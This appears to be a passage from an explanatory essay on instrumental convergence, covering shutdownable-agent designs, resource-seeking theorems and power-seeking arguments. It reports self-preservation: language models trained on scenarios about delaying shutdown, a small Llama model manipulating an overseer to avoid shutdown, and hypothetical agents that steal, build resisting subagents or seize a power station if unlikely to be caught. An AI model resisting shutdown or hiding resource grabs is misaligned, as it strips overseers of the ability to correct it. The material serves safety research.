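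The physicist Erwin Schrödinger proposed informally that organisms must keep themselves in a low-entropy state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert explain why by citing an estimate that only about one in $2^{46,000,000}$ possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms makes a living bacterium. A high-entropy system, spread over a large share of the possible arrangements, would almost never be in a living one. Low entropy is therefore necessary for staying alive, though it isn't sufficient.

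They add a measure of how valuable information is for a system's continued existence. It is the difference between the system's viability after time $\tau$ and what its viability would have been if someone had scrambled the connection between the system and its surroundings at the start.

- If someone swaps rocks between fields, they are about as likely as before to crumble into dust within a year. The information is worth almost nothing to a rock.
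- A hurricane runs on the flow of energy from warm sea to cold air. If someone could move it over a different warm sea, it would be much the same an hour later, so the value is low here too.
- A bird that has hidden food and remembers where is much worse off in a random forest. Its memory no longer leads to food, and it is more likely to die within the year.

The value can also be negative, as it is for a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how much of a system's information matters by finding the smallest amount that leaves viability unchanged. In their example, a system has one bit of information about which of two places holds food and 1,000 bits that do nothing to keep it going. It needs only one of its 1,001 bits. That bit may take very little energy to acquire and still lead the system to a large supply of free energy.

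Kolchinsky and Wolpert write that when an agent has an assigned goal and acts over time, continuing to exist is "almost always" necessary for doing well. This is close to Russell's point, and it doesn't imply that every AI system aims to persist. Viability is defined even for rocks, which have no goals, and the scientist studying a system chooses how to measure it. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that a system remains the same thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

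A chatbot would do poorly on the scrambling test. If its operators moved it to another data centre with the same power and cooling, anything it knew about the old building would become useless, but it would run just as well. In that respect it is more like the hurricane than the bird, because people and other machines maintain its hardware. A robot that had to find its own power sockets would be more like the bird. Even then, the test would measure how much the robot's continued existence depended on what it knew, not whether survival was its goal, since it might look for sockets only so that it could deliver coffee.

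### Designs that change the value of shutdown

If an agent's reason to avoid shutdown comes from its goal, designers can try to build agents without that reason. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists a range of proposals, several of which change some part of the calculation above.

| Proposal | What it changes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline in the goal | Success after a set time is worth nothing | The agent can still have reason to resist before the deadline |
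| Compensation for stopping | Shutdown is worth as much as continuing | The agent has no reason to keep the off switch working |
| A belief that shutdown is impossible | The agent sees no threat to remove | It may discover the truth |
| Shutdown as the final goal | Stopping counts as success | It may stop before doing any useful work |

Russell's remedy is to make the robot uncertain about what people want. An attempt to switch it off is then evidence that it is about to do harm. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 units to its owner and a 40 percent chance of doing 20 units of damage, and that the owner knows which will happen. Disabling the switch and going ahead is worth $6-8=-2$ on average. Leaving the switch alone is worth 6, because the owner will stop the harmful plan and allow the good one.

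The advantage can disappear when the robot is confident and the owner makes mistakes. If the plan has a 95 percent chance of being good, going ahead regardless is worth 8.5 units, while leaving the switch alone is worth 8.45 if the owner makes the wrong choice one time in ten. Clark applies the survival argument only to agents that expect no benefit from being corrected. An agent certain of its goal may still want people to be able to intervene, because they might catch errors in how it carries out the goal.

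Thorstad makes a related point with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting in the street but drops it when told to, because the request changes its preference. Thorstad argues that formal results predicting resistance leave this out, since they describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request could change both the agent's beliefs and its preferred outcome. But it would not affect an agent that cared nothing for human wishes, so the argument works only if training has already instilled some concern for them.

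### No preference between lives of different length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a design meant to work even if the agent's goals turn out badly. Thornley had earlier proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better with its off button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Cullen and colleagues point out that this theorem and others like it assume *complete* preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's design drops this assumption.

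The agent has preferences only between lives (trajectories) of the same length. For example, a paperclip-making agent of this kind would prefer making five clips to making four if it would be shut down at the same time either way, but it would have no preference between a short life with four clips and a long one with five. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

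This lack of preference differs from indifference. If you are indifferent between two cups of coffee, adding a biscuit to one makes you prefer it. The paperclip agent still chooses at random even when one of the two lives gains a clip. If it were indifferent, the extra clips it could make by living longer would make it prefer to stay on.

Thornley's main example has two options. Resisting shutdown costs the agent one paperclip now and makes a longer life much more likely.

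| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the longer life | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Clips if life is short | 1 | 0 |
| Clips if life is long | 3 | 2 |
| Expected clips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each possible length of its life. Whether its life is short or long, it makes more paperclips by allowing shutdown than by resisting, so it always allows shutdown.

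Thornley's argument assumes that a competent agent with no preference between lengths of life won't give up anything to make one length more likely. Thornley illustrates this with an ice cream shop where a spinning wheel decides your flavour. If you have no preference among the flavours on the wheel, you won't give the seller a dollar to bias it. Training should encourage this behaviour, since a robot that bribes a barista for one of two identical coffees wastes its user's money.

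The result also requires that resisting shutdown use up some of the agent's resources. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because the agent can't also use that time, energy and compute to make paperclips. One exception is an agent that blocks its off button by accident, by building its factory on top of it because that is the best site. If there were several ways to shut the agent down, it would be unlikely to block them all by accident.

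With some further assumptions, the agent ranks option $X$ by

$$\sum_l u_l(X) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_l P(l\mid X)\,u_l(X),$$

where $u_l(X)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the agent's life has length $l$. The agent leaves out the probability of each length, so changing that probability gains it nothing. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still make long-term investments. Offered one dollar now or three dollars later if it is still running, the agent totals $1+1$ for the first option and $0+3$ for the second, and it invests.

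*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with Russell's idea of a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences. The paper splits every act into two parts, a yes-or-no choice about shutdown and everything else, and requires preferences about each part to be independent of preferences about the other.

### What researchers have trained so far

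The first experiment, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, published in 2025, trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid. The agents learned to vary the length of their lives and to collect coins well at each length. Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks, including language models. Their grids contain a button that delays shutdown, and an agent plays each one 32 times without remembering its earlier choices. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns it

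$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen the present length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect at that length, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. After three long lives in a row, with two lengths available, another long life multiplies the reward by 0.85 and a short one multiplies it by 1.17. Since the agent can't keep count, its best strategy is to choose at random and then collect as much as it can.

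On grids they had not seen before, the agents scored about 0.75 for randomness, where 1 means an even split between two lengths. A steady split of about 79 to 21 would give the same score. The share of available coins they collected at their chosen length was also 11 or 18 percent larger, depending on the training algorithm, than the share collected by agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random behaviour kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

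These tests show whether an agent lacks a preference between lengths, but the safety argument is about whether it will accept a lower score to influence them. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted on the forum LessWrong, tests this with two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models read 500 written scenarios in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length. Before training, the average probability of choosing the delay was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. For both models, the share of scenarios in which the delay was the most likely choice fell from more than half to less than 1%.

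The training scenarios had involved no such gambles, so the models had generalised to a new kind of choice. But a 30 percent chance of accepting a loss to delay shutdown is still far from Thornley's prediction that the agent never does so. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to delay shutdown even when that improved its score at every length. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 percent. All these models chose from labelled options in a text, and none faced an actual shutdown.

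### Objections to the design

An agent that ignores its effect on its own lifespan may behave recklessly. In Thornley's example, an agent that makes money for its user can earn one dollar honestly or steal two, and if it is still running afterwards it will make another hundred. Stealing makes early shutdown 99 percent likely, while honest work makes it 1 percent likely. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing. The agent steals anyway, because stealing brings in one dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to avoid theft. This is a good answer only if people can notice the mistake and undo the damage.

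Thorstad objects that training an agent to choose at random between a shorter and a longer life can hurt its performance. Suppose an agent's life lasts two steps, and pressing a button extends it to five. The trained agent chooses between the two lengths at random, no matter how many coins the longer life offers. Thorstad compares this to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he is jailed, he would be better off not having paid, and forgets that paying keeps him out of jail.

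Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for ten dollars to protect your car. You should pay, because paying makes damage less likely, even though you would rather not have paid whether or not you come back to a smashed windscreen. That argument against paying fails because you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a smashed one. Thornley's agent has no such preference between lives of different length, so its choices are consistent. The user may well prefer the longer life and its coins, but can avoid much of the loss from a shorter life when they are able to leave the agent running.

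Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so an agent indifferent to its lifespan can still have reason to avoid damage. A rubbish-collecting robot hit by a car has not received the signal, so its life counts as the same length as if it had not been hit, but it collects less rubbish. It therefore has reason to wait for a gap in the traffic.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a choice rule under which no sequence of trades forces it into a loss. This addresses another worry, that such preferences leave an agent open to the losing trades Omohundro described.

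The design is less secure when an agent can commit itself in advance. In one of Thornley's examples, a coin toss will decide whether the agent's last step of work earns money. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the toss makes that step profitable. The robot raises the agent's average earnings from 2.5 to 3.3 units if it shuts down later, without lowering them if it shuts down earlier, so the agent builds it. Thornley expects such commitments to be expensive and easy to notice.

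Subagents, or helpers that an agent creates, raise a similar problem even without a coin toss. In a reply on LessWrong, one of the researchers conceded that the preference structure alone doesn't guarantee that the agent won't create them if doing so looks worthwhile however long it survives. Exact copies would share the agent's lack of concern about shutdown, but newly designed subagents might not. The researcher still hopes that the agent would not give up anything to hide them, which would give people a chance to step in.

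## From a minimum to as much as possible: when more resources are worth taking

Omohundro and Bostrom predict that a capable agent would keep gathering energy and matter long after it had enough to do its job. Whether an agent would do this depends on what it could still gain from the surplus.

### One more joule

In Arbital, Yudkowsky gives a condition under which a goal calls for every joule within reach. For every plan $\pi$ there must be another plan $\pi'$ that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility:

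$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi'] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi].$$

An agent with such a goal can always improve its plan by adding energy, so it stops only when it can get no more. The improvement may be tiny, but it must be a net improvement, because $\pi'$ includes whatever the agent must do to get the extra joule.

Making paperclips meets the condition if a little more energy always makes more paperclips possible. Kinder goals can meet it too. Yudkowsky gives the example of a superintelligence that wants a civilisation full of happy beings, since a little more energy would support more of them or let them live longer.

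*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of calculating as many digits of a number as possible. No amount of computing power would finish that job, but a program that only had to find the first million digits of pi could do so on a laptop.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked what a maximising agent would do to a part of the world it has no interest in. Their model divides the universe into $n$ regions, each in some state $s_i$. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and a fixed rule determines the region's next state. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions. The share it sends to a region determines what it can do there, and those actions can use up resources, return them or produce new ones.

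The agent's utility is the sum of a separate score for each region's final state:

$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i).$$

An agent is *indifferent* to region $i$ if $U_i$ is the same whatever state the region ends up in. One region can affect another only through the shared pool. The agent chooses a strategy with the highest total among those its resources allow.

A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that returns everything it borrows at each step and produces something new at least once. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it, but their definition covers a solar panel only if one step of the model is long enough for the panel to return that energy. A *free lunch* doesn't need to borrow anything.

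They prove three theorems about when the agent takes resources from region $i$.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region $i$, and the region contains a cheap lunch that borrows only resources that some optimal strategy leaves unused. Then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from region $i$. The proof adds the cheap lunch to the original strategy. This changes nothing the agent values, so total utility stays the same. The agent loses nothing by taking the resources, but it may not gain anything.

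**Theorem 2.** Let $u$ be the highest total the agent can reach elsewhere without using anything from region $i$. Suppose a cheap lunch in region $i$ would supply the resources for a plan $b$ elsewhere, with

$$U(b) > u.$$

If the agent is indifferent to region $i$, every optimal strategy then takes resources from it.

**Theorem 3.** Now suppose that the agent cares about region $i$ to some extent. Let $\Delta u_i$ be the difference between the best and worst scores the region could have. Every optimal strategy still takes resources from it if

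$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_i.$$

In an example from Arbital, someone who values a particular oak tree won't cut it down for wood just because most people would. By Theorem 3, they will cut it down if the wood is worth enough to them.

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Each theorem applies to one given goal, unlike the theorems of Turner, Smith and colleagues about keeping options open, which count how many goals lead to the same behaviour. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also don't prove their broader claim that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". Each of their theorems shows only that the agent takes something from region $i$, and the agent could still leave most of the region alone.

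### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, to show an agent stripping a region of almost all its resources. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can *burn* a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

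Suppose there are two regions, a workshop that starts as 0000 and a meadow that starts as 1111. Each 1 in the workshop is worth one unit to the agent, each 1 in the meadow is worth $w$, and the agent starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves the meadow alone, it has to get its energy from the workshop, so it burns two of the 0s there and uses the energy to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns the whole meadow, it gets four units of energy, enough to turn all four of the workshop's 0s into 1s.

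| Meadow bits burned | 1s in the workshop | 1s left in the meadow | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | $2 + 4w$ |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | $3 + 2w$ |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | $4$ |

Burning an odd number of meadow bits never does better than the best of these. Every two meadow bits the agent burns add only one 1 to the workshop, so it leaves the meadow alone when $2w > 1$, that is, when $w > \tfrac12$. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. Here $U(b)=4$, $u=2$ and $\Delta u_i = 4w$, so the agent must take something from the meadow if $4 > 2 + 4w$, that is, if $w < \tfrac12$.

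An agent that cares a lot about the meadow may still ruin it for whoever lives there. Suppose the meadow starts as 0101, its inhabitants like it that way, and $w = 2$. The agent gets at most 6 units if it leaves the meadow alone, but it can get 9 by burning bits in the workshop and using some of the energy to turn the meadow into 1111. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent of this type either optimises a region for its own values or uses it as fuel.

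How much energy the agent takes also depends on how much it has left to do. If the workshop starts as 0111, a single unit of energy completes it. An agent with $w = 0$ then has no reason either to burn the other three meadow bits or to leave them, but an agent with any $w$ between zero and one spares them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about, but they assume that the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits.

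### Would a powerful agent go elsewhere?

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant in the universe that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent that can mine the asteroids can also mine the Earth, and has reason to do both unless stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. They find it hard to believe that it would. Using figures from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, they estimate that each square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and holds about $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter.

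Over about $1.5\times10^{14}$ square metres of land, that comes to roughly $1.5\times10^{22}$ joules in living matter, which the Sun gives off in 40 millionths of a second. The Earth would therefore add very little to the supply of an agent that could collect most of the Sun's output, but it would still be worth having by the one-more-joule condition.

The Bit Universe shows when Tipler could be right. Abundant resources elsewhere protect the meadow if the agent's needs are limited and it cares about the meadow at least a little. Suppose we add a desert that starts as 1111 and that the agent doesn't care about. The agent can now complete the workshop by burning the desert, so it spares the meadow if it cares about it even slightly. If we also add a second workshop that starts as 0000, the agent could use the energy from both the desert and the meadow, and it again spares the meadow only if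 $w$ is above one half.

### What the model leaves out

The agent in this model knows exactly what every action will do and always finds the best strategy. The model treats other agents as part of the environment, and the agent can predict them perfectly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that no real system could do this. They argue that a powerful system that only approximates such an agent would very probably strip the same regions of resources if it could work out how. Their model can't show how capable a system must be to start doing this.

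The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, which makes survival awkward to represent. One could represent death by adding a rule that the agent permanently loses all its useful actions if some region enters a certain state. Computing power needs a similar rule, such as letting the agent act only once every hundred steps until it acquires certain resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call these solutions ad hoc. The model therefore includes compute and survival, two of the three requirements in the argument about AI, only if someone adds special rules for them.

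The model also leaves out time. Only the final state counts, so delay alone doesn't make an outcome worse for the agent. A real agent with a deadline might never use a poor source of energy while a better one was still available.

### Goals that can be finished

Giving an agent a goal it can complete may not be enough to limit the resources it takes, because it can keep using more to make success more certain. Someone who wants one stick of gum could likewise buy a second packet in case the first is empty. In Yudkowsky's button example, an agent might have a plan that keeps the button pressed with probability 0.999. Arbital suggests that another plan could raise this to 0.9999 by using the mass-energy of one more star.

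How much this matters depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls and what each further reduction costs. Suppose that success is worth 100 units and that each unit of resources halves the chance of failure, which is certain if the agent has no resources. The agent's chance of success with $r$ units is then $1 - 2^{-r}$, and the last of those units adds

$$100 \times 2^{-r}$$

to the expected value. If each unit of resources costs $c$, the agent keeps taking more as long as this gain is greater than $c$. The table compares it with an agent whose goal is open-ended and gains 10 units from every unit of resources.

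| Cost of each unit, $c$ | Units taken for the completable goal | Units taken for the open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | All available |
| 0.001 | 16 | All available |
| 0 | All available | All available |

If resources cost nothing, the first agent never stops taking them, because the gain from another unit shrinks but never reaches zero. Even a very small cost makes it stop, and cutting that cost to a thousandth adds only ten units to what it takes. The result is less comforting if the risk falls more slowly. If the chance of failure with $r$ units is $1/(r+1)$, cutting the cost from 1 to 0.001 raises what the agent takes from 9 units to 315.

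The objection about certainty is therefore correct for an agent that loses nothing by acquiring more resources. This case is more realistic than it may seem, because what counts as a loss depends only on the agent's own goal. An agent that cares only about the button has no reason to avoid a large electricity bill, unless paying it makes the button less safe. Such an agent will limit the resources it takes only if its designers build a penalty for taking them into its goal, or if acquiring them puts the goal at risk.

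Suppose an agent with a completable goal already has a 99.9 percent chance of success, and seizing a power station without getting caught would raise this to 99.99 percent. Suppose also that its operators would shut it down and end the project if they caught it. The attempt is then worth making only if the chance of getting caught is below about 0.09 percent. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and could double its output by seizing the station, would accept any chance below 50 percent. The agent with the completable goal is cautious only as long as people can detect and punish theft.

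Acquiring resources can also use up things the agent needs. A paperclip maker has no reason to take apart a working paperclip factory for its steel, as Arbital notes, at least until the factory has made all the clips it will make.

### Penalties and thresholds

Designers could subtract a penalty for the agent's impact on the world from its goal score. Yudkowsky accepts that such an agent might take only the minimum resources, provided that its goals also need only bounded effort within a bounded region of space and time.

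The numbers above show why both parts matter. Suppose impact grows in proportion to resources used. For the open-ended goal, each unit is worth 10, so the agent takes everything if the penalty is 9 per unit and does nothing if it is 11. No penalty of this kind produces a moderate agent. For the completable goal, a penalty of 1 per unit stops the agent at six units, and a small error in the penalty makes little difference.

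Somebody still has to define impact so that the agent can't evade the penalty. If the penalty covers only what the agent holds, the agent can build a helper to hold the rest. Yudkowsky expects most goals to lack both the bound and the penalty, so he thinks engineers would have to add them deliberately. If they failed, he thinks the agent would go back to taking as much as possible.

Another proposal goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1956 described agents that *satisfice*, accepting any plan that is good enough. An agent that needs only a 99 percent chance of success could stop at seven units in the example above. But a plan that uses seven thousand units also meets that threshold, and the rule doesn't favour the smaller plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that building a powerful maximising helper would be a sure way to meet the threshold.

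### Trade or seizure

Even an agent that wants as many resources as possible may find it easier to trade for them than to steal them. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would have to become ethical because trade and cooperation are also convergent instrumental goals. J. Storrs Hall had made a similar argument from comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

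In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent trades only while trading yields more than taking resources by force. Suppose people would supply an agent with 10 units a year for 30 years, or 300 units in total. Trying to seize everything would yield 400 units if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. With even odds of success, seizure is worth 200 units on average, so the agent trades. With a 99 percent chance of success, seizure is worth 396, so the agent stops trading.

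Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore think Waser's argument is reasonable for machines that are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The argument is also stronger while the agent needs people to run what it would seize. Comparative advantage doesn't change the conclusion for a machine that needs nobody. It shows that trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but such a machine could instead take their land and energy and use those resources for machines that produce more.

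Arbital makes the same comparison for an unopposed paperclip maker. If it could produce $10^{55}$ clips by expanding without regard to anyone's property, respecting property would be a convergent strategy only if it produced at least as many.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine whose task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He speculated that it might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls a version from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which the AI turns the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing.

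On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Grey Enlightenment (2026) points out in *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis...* that Alpöge did not disclose how much computing power the work took. The time it took is easier to estimate. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alpöge's own timeline of advances, which starts on 6 October with a result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that mentions months of repeated work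 with Claude under expert guidance.

OpenAI disclosed more about its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous problem in mathematics. According to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its agents resolved the problem in September after about 88 hours and some 130 billion output tokens. If each token took 100 joules, a hundred times Tkachenko's estimate for a smaller model, the total would be $1.3\times10^{13}$ joules. That is about three hours of New Carlisle's peak demand, or the energy in the living matter on 13 hectares of average land by Freitas's figures.

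These results put an upper limit on the minimum resources needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and they show that consuming a planet was never a prerequisite. The true minimum may be far below what Alpöge and Claude used. A version of the proof only 76,000 lines long appeared within five days of the announcement, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a check of it. A shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to find, but it shows how much of the first one was unnecessary.

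Minsky's machine would not have known any of this in advance. Forecasters had expected the problem to take years longer, and a machine that shared their view might have thought the quickest way to a proof was to build more computers first. If the hypothesis had been impossible to prove, no amount of computing would have been enough, and a machine that didn't know this could have kept seeking more.

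Finding the proof may not be enough, either, for an agent that wants to be as certain as possible. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent program checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. Several other programs also accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Williams notes that the result could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That settles the question for mathematicians, but an agent that cared only about the probability of having a valid proof could still write another checker and build another computer to run it on.

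In August 2026 Anthropic described an earlier attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found a lesser result along the way, offered to write up its findings, and recommended that a human number theorist check them. So an AI system can take on Minsky's task, fail, and stop. But people directed the work, and Claude was not an unlimited maximiser. The attempt is evidence about how one company's model behaves, and it doesn't show what such a maximiser would do with the same instruction.

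### Leaving the kitchen usable

The discussion so far treats a resource as something the agent either takes or leaves. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that pursuing something as a means gives an agent reason to leave other things in good order.

They begin with a baker whose only goal is to make one chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the baker doesn't care if the oven melts. But if the baker has to go out for cocoa powder first, the oven and the eggs need to be intact when the baker gets back. Getting the cocoa is an instrumental goal, so it comes with an unstated condition that the baker shouldn't spoil the other things the cake needs.

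The condition is broader in a restaurant, where a chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow and shares the kitchen with other chefs. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish. A chef who cared about a single cake might take all of them, but one who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success keeps them available to colleagues and puts the eggs back where the others will look for them.

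Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI whose goals are all of this instrumental kind, with no final goal. It would avoid interfering with things useful for a wide range of purposes. They hope this would make it *corrigible*, meaning it would let people correct it and would not work against them.

The most important objection in the comments on the essay is that all the chefs want the same restaurant to succeed. One commenter predicted that an agent with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect anyone with different final goals. The reply was that the agent would do this only if it didn't interfere with the subgoals of a wide variety of final goals. It might build many batteries, but it would leave them where others could easily use them. The commenter also asked whether people could spend the money in the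 agent's pocket. Someone else answered that people generally couldn't use the agent's matter or energy either, because it would be using them for whatever they had asked it to do.

Another commenter compared the idea to prices. A single AI in charge of many robots might give iron ore, robot-hours and the right to make noise an internal price, and let each part of its plan use a resource only if the benefit exceeded the price. These prices would give an AI with a completable goal the reason it needs to stop taking more resources. But they would reflect only the needs that the AI counted. In the Bit Universe, the meadow would have a high price if its energy were useful in the workshop, but if $w$ were zero, its inhabitants' needs would add nothing to that price.

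A third commenter made a similar point with cockroaches. The rules that keep a kitchen usable for chefs do little to keep it liveable for insects. Machines might maintain power lines and repair shops for one another without keeping the air breathable, since they don't breathe.

Some of the objections apply even among chefs who share a goal. A head chef may have to close the restaurant for renovation, which helps the restaurant but stops all the chefs from cooking in the meantime. A strict rule against getting in each other's way would forbid this, and one commenter feared that strict rules would paralyse an agent. The reply, in the discussion of prices, was that the essay didn't depend on strict rules and that an agent could respect widely useful property rights instead.

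The argument is weakest when agents are in conflict. Commenters pointed to policing and war, where one side aims to stop the other from achieving its goals. Leaving resources in predictable places helps colleagues, but a chef who expects a rival to steal the eggs has reason to hide them.

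## From useful to pursued: what the requirements let us predict

Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few of them rob banks. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He distinguishes three claims that people often conflate when arguing about AI.

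| Claim | About AI | About money |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Power would help with most goals | Money would help Thorstad with many of his |
| Pursuit | Most capable agents would act to get power | He hopes to receive his salary every month |
| Catastrophic pursuit | They would seek so much that success would permanently disempower humanity | Very few people try to take control of the world |

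Like Thorstad's scruples, the time and risk involved can keep an agent from pursuing something useful. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take and he might fail anyway.

Thorstad argues that to cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that harm. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He accepts that training can produce faulty goals. For example, researchers trained a program to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys as a goal in itself. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. But he doubts that a system trained on text from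 nearly every area of human knowledge would go wrong in such a simple way.

As an illustration, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that it could recognise the objection, but is weak evidence about how an agent would act, since an agent that intended to do harm could give the same answer.

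### Drawing an agent's desires at random

We know roughly what Thorstad values, so we can predict that he won't rob a bank. Gallow asks what we could predict about a very intelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He grants, for the sake of argument, that we should then treat those desires as a random draw.

He starts with a finite list of worlds, which are complete ways things could turn out. Each world includes the agent's own choices as well as their results, so the agent may care about how it gets something. A desire function $D$ assigns a utility to each world $W$, and the agent compares its acts by their expected utility. $P_A(W)$ is the probability of $W$ when the agent does $A$.

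Gallow draws the numbers $D(W)$ independently, so we can't infer how much the agent likes one world from how much it likes another. All the draws have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. An agent choosing between any two acts is therefore as likely to prefer one as the other. For example, a chess robot that can only resist shutdown or allow it is as likely to prefer resisting as allowing it.

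With three or more acts, some are more likely than others to be the agent's favourite. Suppose each $D(W)$ comes from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Our uncertainty about the expected utility of act $A$ then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

This is $\sigma$ for an act that is sure to bring about one particular world, and $\sigma/2$ for an act that could equally well lead to any of four. An average of four draws is rarely extreme, so the uncertain act is less often the best or the worst available. The agent is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias can be slight. In Gallow's example with three acts, the chances of choosing each are 38, 33 and 29 percent. He also proves that each of $n$ acts has at least a $1/2^{\,n-1}$ chance of being chosen, so if allowing shutdown is one of three acts, the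 agent has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing it.

Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's desires too, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires or adopt new ones, and will then choose between prizes $a$ and $b$. With the new desires it would certainly choose $a$. It can therefore end up in one of three worlds: it keeps its desires and gets $a$, keeps them and gets $b$, or changes them and gets $a$. Write $D_{ka}$, $D_{kb}$ and $D_{ca}$ for how much it now likes each. It keeps its desires if the better of the first two beats the third. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so

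$$P(\text{keep}) = P\big(\max(D_{ka}, D_{kb}) > D_{ca}\big) = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. This objection doesn't affect the calculation, because Gallow's agent looks ahead and judges both options by its present desires. But it does mean that we can predict goal preservation only if we assume that agents look ahead in this way.

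The third bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent sees one of five prizes each day and must either take it or wait for the next. Only one of the five possible plans is to take the first prize, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

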